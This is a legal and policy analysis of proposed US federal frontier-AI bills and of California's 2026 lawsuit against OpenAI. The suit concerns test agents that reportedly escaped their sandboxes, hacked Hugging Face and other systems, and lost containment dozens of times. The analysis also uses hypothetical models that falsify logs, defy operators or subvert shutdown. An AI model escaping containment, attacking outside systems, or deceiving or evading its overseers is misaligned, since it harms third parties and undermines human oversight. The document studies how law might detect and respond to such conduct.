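Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but some of its bills would cover more harmless escapes than state laws do, because they do not require a loss of control to injure someone. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, still uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but mainly to decide when the government may stop a model.

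### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) has an unusually long definition of loss of control. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming;
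- departs from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond the scope that people intended;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm. The argument for extending that requirement to the other six is weak, because the items are alternatives and subverting a shutdown mechanism is worth detecting before anyone is hurt. A lawyer could still argue for it based on the word "otherwise". Disobedience would then count only if it was harmful to humanity, which would exclude ordinary software faults.

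The bill doesn't require developers to report these scenarios, so the breadth of the list matters less than it would in a reporting law. It would create a Department of Energy testing program to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, several wider dangers such as threats to critical infrastructure, and attempts at any of them. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. The bill would ban them from deploying a system without doing so, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, but a developer that complied could still deploy a system that did badly in the tests.

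The definition could make the test results hard to use. Suppose one model disobeys an instruction in one of every 1,000 tasks and another in one of every 100. Over 10,000 tasks, both are almost certain to disobey at least once, so the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario is close to 100% for both. The testers would learn much more by measuring how often each of the seven kinds of behavior occurred.

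The bill's definition of scheming improves on the states' deception clause by covering deception of a system's operators as well as its designers. Lying to an outside tester, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could therefore count as scheming.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by MIRI, a research nonprofit concerned with extinction risks from AI, welcomed the bill as a way for the government to keep track of a fast-changing technology and found only small faults in it. A broad definition of loss of control suits that purpose because a testing program can look for many kinds of behavior and discard those that turn out not to matter.

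### How the FRONTIER Act changed the states' definitions

The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released on June 4, 2026 (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the state laws and found that a critical safety incident no longer required actual harm, but that the draft left out models that deceive their developers. The draft also did not require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident.

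Three sponsors from each party introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. They had therefore dropped the harm requirement before the public knew about the break-in.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restored the deception clause and the single-incident requirement. It lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws but omits the words about death or injury from two of them. One is any unauthorized access to, or modification or removal of, a frontier model's weights. The other is "Loss of control of such model".

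The change would affect two of the four invented cases used earlier for California. A developer would have to report the theft of its model's weights, even if police recovered the only copy before anyone ran it. It would also have to report an agent that defied its operators and destroyed a payment company's records, costing $900 million. The warehouse robot that ignored a stop command and bruised a worker would remain reportable. The model that falsified its logs would still be doubtful, because the deception clause is the same as the states'.

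### Reporting a loss of control and stopping a model

The FRONTIER Act would require developers of any size to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The confidential report would go to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. It would include the date, the reason the event qualified and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

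If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The state laws have a similar rule, but it usually requires no report until someone is hurt. Under the federal bill, the escape itself would count as the incident, so the agency could receive a warning before the first injury.

The bill sets a much higher threshold for stopping a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as California law, including the same two figures and item on models that evade control.

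If an agent escapes its sandbox and the worst foreseeable result is 40 injuries, its developer must therefore report the escape. But the Secretary can't suspend the model under this section, however likely the injuries are.

As an intermediate step, the bill would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside assessor, which would report at least every six months. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, even if nobody had been hurt. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. Later regulations would determine when a company must correct the problems an assessor finds.

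*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, summarized the design as letting the government "see a lot, but still only act on large events". That is broadly right, but the Secretary could act on the risk of a large event before it happened, and ordering an outside assessment is also an action.

The higher threshold is reasonable, because an order could stop a company's main product before any court had reviewed the decision. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without advance notice if there was no time to give it. The order would last up to 45 days, and until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. The company could ask for a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a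 new finding. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

The word "imminent" may limit this power less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". If a model has a material chance of causing a disaster next year, the risk is present today, even though the disaster isn't close. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary act on almost any catastrophic risk. A court might instead require the disaster itself to be near, because otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing.

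The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the two thresholds might have worked. The agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's own systems was discovered on July 5. If that was a loss of control, a report would have been due by July 8. The Under Secretary could then have asked for an outside assessment, but it would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in, because the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers by the end of July 11.

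The Secretary would have had an arguable case for an emergency order. The attack was one of the listed types, but the Secretary would also have needed grounds to think that continued testing could contribute to a disaster above the thresholds. The agents' hacking skill and the repeated containment failures would have supported that view. The limited damage and people's ability to stop the agents would have counted against it.

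### The undefined term

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws define "loss of control". The state laws require an injury, which excludes most doubtful cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, which has no such requirement, whether a company has to report depends on what the phrase means. Even the July break-in might not have been a loss of control under the view that OpenAI's witness gave California legislators in August.

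The penalties could instead push careful companies to report doubtful cases. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report that was 30 days late could cost $30 million. A company with a narrow definition of control would still report very little, and the government would have difficulty comparing its reports with those of a careful company.

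The Under Secretary could fix this by defining an incident, but none of the powers listed in the bill expressly covers doing so. Those powers include making rules on the form and content of reports, on companies' safety frameworks and on outside assessors. It would be better for Congress to write a short list of recognizable events into the bill and let the Under Secretary add to it.

The Institute for Security and Technology made a related criticism in June 2026, in comments on what appears to be OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It said that metrics for loss of control, evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors "do not yet exist". It warned that the proposal compressed several years of work into single sentences.

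This criticism is strongest where a law requires someone to measure risk. An employee needs no metric to recognize that an agent has broken into another company's server, so the lack of one is a poor reason to delay reporting. But an assessor under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether a company's precautions were adequate by judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

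Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes a simple cost-benefit test. If the true chance of disaster is 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. An assessor without a reliable way to measure loss of control could not tell these cases apart. Many people would also object to accepting a 1% chance of such a disaster, however useful the model was.

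### Overriding the states

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would have improved early warning of harmless losses of control, because it would have created a federal duty to report them and replaced state duties that usually do not apply to them. State attorneys general could also have chosen to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties.

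But the bill would have prevented states from requiring reports of kinds of incident it did not cover. For example, the federal list does not include a "material failure of a safety mitigation", so states could not have required developers to report one. If a company discovered that its monitoring system had been off for a week but found no sign that it had lost control of a model, it might not have had to tell anyone. Congress could have avoided this gap by overriding state reporting rules only for the incidents on the federal list.

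Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on August 24 that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in by adding language on containing models. The July text required safety frameworks to cover the security of model weights, but it had no specific requirement to keep a running agent inside its test environment. In the Hugging Face case, the agents escaped their test environment while the model weights stayed in place.

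In the same month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, The Next Web reported. The simplest way to make the law cover escapes that cause no harm would be to delete the words about death and injury from its loss-of-control clause, as the FRONTIER Act does, and to define "loss of control."

OpenAI's request left little time for an amendment in 2026. California's legislature must pass ordinary bills by August 31 in even-numbered years, so a change that missed that date would normally have to wait for the new session in December. The state still has to decide how to implement SB 53, and Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that its choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. But officials can't remove the injury requirement through implementation, because it is in the statute.

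### Anthropic's draft and other powers to block models

Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill to lawmakers, and Politico published the leaked text on October 16, 2026. The draft would reportedly allow the government to block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk above the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and would handle containment failures separately.

Separating the two is sensible in principle, but it leaves a gap when containment failures keep happening. If a model escapes three times without hurting anyone, and officials can't show that a catastrophe is imminent, a law of this kind gives them no power to block the model.

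Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. He thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns and feared that passing it would forestall stronger regulation. Other critics included Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

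A high threshold protects companies from officials who might use a vague safety power to punish them for something else. The risk of such misuse is a good reason for clear conditions and quick court review, but a weaker reason to require a forecast of more than 50 casualties. Congress could instead let officials take a smaller step after a containment failure, such as pausing the test involved until the developer fixes the fault.

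Hashim's claim that the draft would weaken the government's position depends on what the government can already do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. Replacing that approach with a law that let officials block a model only in an emergency would weaken the government's position. The July FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, because its emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

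Other proposals base the power to stop a system on what it can do. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system deemed capable of "catastrophic harm".

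The duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism resembles the American nuclear rule on safety functions, because a developer could violate the duty even if no accident occurred. It would be useful against an agent running on the developer's own computers, but much less so against a stolen copy.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban is the strictest form of capability threshold, because it would apply even to a system that had never disobeyed anyone.

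### The proposals of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three major proposals before it: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which had been one of the main features of the July version of Trahan's bill. Under any of the three, California could keep SB 53 and add a broader duty to report escapes.

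The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its effect on loss of control will depend heavily on whether it keeps the July bill's reporting trigger. If it does, companies will have to report harmless losses of control to the federal government even where state law does not require a report.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement doesn't depend on proving that anyone has lost control, but approval at release would come too late to prevent an escape during testing. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so its developer would not yet have needed approval. A licensing law therefore still needs a separate rule for internal use.

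The SAFE AI Act has two Democratic sponsors, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Jacobs partly justified the bill by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to the announcement, the bill would provide for incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement gives no casualty figure and does not define loss of control.

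According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The liability rule could cover many losses of control without using the term. A court would ask whether the developer intended what the model did, which is much easier to establish than whether the model meant to evade control. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, which was a third party. The older law on dangerous activities covers only physical harm, and the rule could also fill that gap if the final text lets a company recover the cost of rebuilding its computers.

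The word "unintended" is broad, however. It could also cover a chatbot's false account of someone's criminal record, since the developer didn't intend it and that person is a third party. Congress would have to decide whether to include such cases and whether a careful developer should still be liable.

The table includes the existing state laws for comparison. "None described" means the sponsors' announcement or the press account gives no figure for that rule.

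| Text | Trigger | Figure or other measure of harm | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Loss of control that kills or injures someone | One death or injury | Report to the state |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations | None | Developer must join federal testing, which covers loss of control, or pay at least $1 million a day |
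| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: reporting | Loss of control | None | Report within 72 hours, or a fine of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk, including from a model evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Government may suspend or restrict the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | System deemed capable of catastrophic harm | "Catastrophic harm" | Government may order a shutdown |
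| Anthropic's leaked draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk | Reportedly the same figures as the FRONTIER Act | Government may block the model |
| Sanders bill | Artificial superintelligence | None described | Permanent ban |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Dangerous model | None described | Government may block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | None described | Developer needs approval first |
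| SAFE AI Act: emergency authority | Dangerous model | "Serious and immediate danger" | Government may stop the model |
| SAFE AI Act: liability | Model's unintended action against a third party | None described | Developer is liable |

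## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and a California official said it fell below SB 53's threshold. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI over it on November 16, 2026, under two much more general laws, one that bans unfair competition and one that lets officials act against public nuisances. Neither requires the state to prove that anyone died or was injured.

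### The allegations and OpenAI's reply

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards it builds into its public models, and that it misled customers and the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's own technical report supports the allegation that there were warning signs before the attack, because staff noticed agents' forbidden internet access in late May.

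Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or entered other systems without permission, including code databases that many applications rely on and foreign government health databases. He claims that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The office's press release gives the figure as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

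The figure is hard to interpret without a list of the incidents. Eighty intrusions into hospital computers would be alarming, but 80 agents that each opened a forbidden web page would mainly indicate weak sandboxes. Bonta may not know which is closer to the truth, because he alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He served a subpoena on September 30. He says OpenAI had answered his subpoenas only with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

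OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the incidents "misalignment" and said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company also says it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

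Other developers have had similar incidents, as Pusateri says, but that is not a defense to either claim. The improvements matter more because they affect whether a judge needs to order anything. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a November 22 newsletter in which Bonta repeated his accusations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal response is due no earlier than December 16.

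### How the complaint uses "loss of control"

The introduction to the complaint uses "loss of control" several times without defining it. Bonta applies the phrase to the Hugging Face attack, which people stopped within days, but he also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

In a related case against five AI developers, a group of nonprofits came slightly closer to a definition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to autonomous cyberattacks and similar "loss of control" events in which AI models "acted without human intervention". Read literally, that last phrase describes most of what an agent does, including the work its user wanted.

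The lack of a definition of "loss of control" barely weakens Bonta's legal claims, because neither law uses the phrase. A judge would not have to decide whether the agents meant to evade anyone. Wells reports that Bonta, at his press conference, rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". He is suing OpenAI for its own decisions about testing, so he does not have to attribute an agent's conduct or state of mind to the company. The definition matters more for the allegation of 80 incidents, which the state could use as evidence of a continuing danger and as grounds for larger penalties.

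### The unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state's Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that each of the three adjectives is a separate ground for a claim.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. For example, plaintiffs in an earlier case accused OpenAI of effectively practicing psychotherapy without a license, a claim that the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called unconventional. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on it or lost money. Courts have not settled on one test for unfairness to consumers. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice, while others require a link to a policy in existing legislation.

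The claim about misleading statements is probably Bonta's strongest. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim under this law over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. OpenAI's statements about its monitoring are similar because they describe how the company runs its own business. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not implement the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI could reply that parts of the framework described plans rather than existing practice, so the claim will depend heavily on the exact wording.

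This claim depends on whether the company misled the public. It would cover a company that promised constant monitoring and did not provide it, even if no agent had ever escaped. If a company had made no promises, the state would need one of the other grounds to hold it responsible for losing control of an agent, even if that happened every week.

### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials abate (end or clean up) a nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53. A year earlier, Bonta said he had secured concessions from OpenAI ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), but the caption does not mention them.

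SB 53 could still support the claim of an unlawful practice. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. A developer can break either rule without hurting anyone, so these rules fit these events much better than the duty to report does.

OpenAI complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Governance Framework, so failing to follow its Preparedness Framework does not automatically breach the law. Bonta would have to show that the monitoring promise was also part of the Frontier Governance Framework, or that OpenAI's statements about it misled people about catastrophic risk. He may have preferred general laws partly because they don't require him to connect a software break-in to a catastrophe.

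OpenAI could argue in its defense that legislators deliberately excluded losses of control that hurt nobody from SB 53. *Cel-Tech* makes that argument difficult. The court held that an unfair competition claim fails if legislators have permitted the conduct, but not merely because they have failed to prohibit it. SB 53 does not require developers to report an escape that hurts nobody, but it does not permit them to let agents escape.

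### The public nuisance claim

Under the Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property by harming health or obstructing the free use of property. It is public if it affects "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court added that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The state must also show that the defendant created or helped create the nuisance.

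| Claim | What the state must prove | Must someone have been injured? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke another law in its business | Only if the other law requires it |
| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | No |
| Unfair practice | Depends on the test the court chooses | No, but the harm may affect the result |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI helped create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a considerable number of people | No, but the interference must be real |

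Under nuisance law, a court can act before a disaster happens. In *County of San Diego v. Carlstrom* (2011), a state appeals court accepted that a fire hazard can be a public nuisance, at least when combined with other conditions. Brush around a house can be a fire hazard even if it has never caught fire. By analogy, a badly secured testing program could be a nuisance before any of its agents reached a hospital.

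But a court might reject a claim based only on fear. In *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners near an airport sued over jet-fuel tanks they feared might explode. An appeals court held that fear of future injury alone could not support a private nuisance claim. The case is a weaker obstacle for Bonta because he is bringing a public nuisance claim and OpenAI's agents have already attacked outsiders.

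Software testing less clearly belongs in this area of law. In *Acuna*, the court approved an injunction against gang members who had taken over a neighborhood in San Jose. That helps the state because it means a nuisance can be a course of conduct rather than a physical object. But the residents there lived with the problem every day, while most internet users did not notice OpenAI's tests.

Bonta argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. That cost would burden many people now, whether or not anyone gets hurt later. To prove it, he would need evidence that organizations, probably including some in California, spent money on precautions because of escaped AI agents and not because of ordinary hackers.

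Critics of public nuisance suits say that states have stretched the doctrine to cover any harmful product. Courts disagree. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court made companies help pay to remove lead paint from homes because they had promoted it for that use while knowing its dangers. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. That objection does not apply to OpenAI, whose agents were running on its own computers, so California's case fits the doctrine better in this respect than many product cases do.

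Whether the interference was unreasonable depends on how the judge describes what OpenAI was doing. Measuring a model's full ability to hack is useful to the public because it shows what safeguards the model needs. Leaving such a test largely unmonitored has little use except to save money. OpenAI has since paid for closer monitoring, which suggests it could have afforded it earlier. The better comparison is therefore between tests with and without monitoring, rather than between testing and not testing.

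### Past incidents and present danger

An injunction is meant to prevent future harm. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), a California appeals court explained that courts do not grant one for completed wrongs unless those wrongs will probably recur. To argue that recurrence is probable, Bonta can cite 80 earlier incidents and the models' growing abilities. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and ended the pause on October 1. OpenAI can cite its new monitoring to argue that recurrence is unlikely.

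Suppose that without improvements there would be another 80 incidents next year, each with a 1% chance of seriously disrupting a widely used service. If the incidents were independent, the chance of at least one serious disruption would be about 55%. Monitoring that prevented nine out of ten incidents would reduce it to about 8%. If each incident had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious disruption, the risk would be below 1% even without the monitoring.

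In all three cases further incidents are very likely, so the state could easily show that agents would escape again. But a judge deciding whether the public is in danger needs to know what the escapes could lead to, and the number 80 doesn't measure that. OpenAI's alleged refusal to describe the incidents therefore matters. If the judge orders OpenAI to hand over the details, they could strengthen the nuisance claim or largely defeat it.

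### What a judge could order

Bonta seeks an injunction, abatement of the alleged nuisance, civil penalties and disgorgement (giving up money made through wrongdoing). Barmann describes the suit as seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list compensation for victims.

The injunction could matter most. It would have to name specific measures, because an order not to lose control of its agents would be too vague to enforce against OpenAI. A judge could require the company to isolate its tests from the internet, monitor agents continuously and tell the state whenever an agent entered an outside system. OpenAI would then have to report even harmless escapes, which SB 53 does not require. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and it might come years after the events that justified it.

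Each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, the maximum would be $88 million. Misleading statements could produce a larger total. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after counting a great many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh products.

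Disgorgement is harder to apply to an unreleased model, because the tests earned nothing. The state would have to connect the alleged deception to money customers paid for other OpenAI products.

### Related suits

Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law, but they do not seek penalties. Their complaint is dated November 12, four days before Bonta sued. The incidents it lists include an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. Because the nonprofits are suing five developers, OpenAI cannot object that they have singled it out.

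Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits can sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court allowed an organization to meet that requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission. The nonprofits may be able to do the same, but money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

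Other governments have sued OpenAI over harm connected with its chatbot. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on users. One of its ten counts is for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* called nuisance an unusual approach that could set a precedent. British Columbia has also sued, accusing OpenAI of failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A ruling in these cases could affect how judges view nuisance claims against AI companies, but it would not settle whether escaped agents that hurt nobody endanger the public.

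A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI was still testing it. Bonta's claims do not depend on a release, because they concern how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them.
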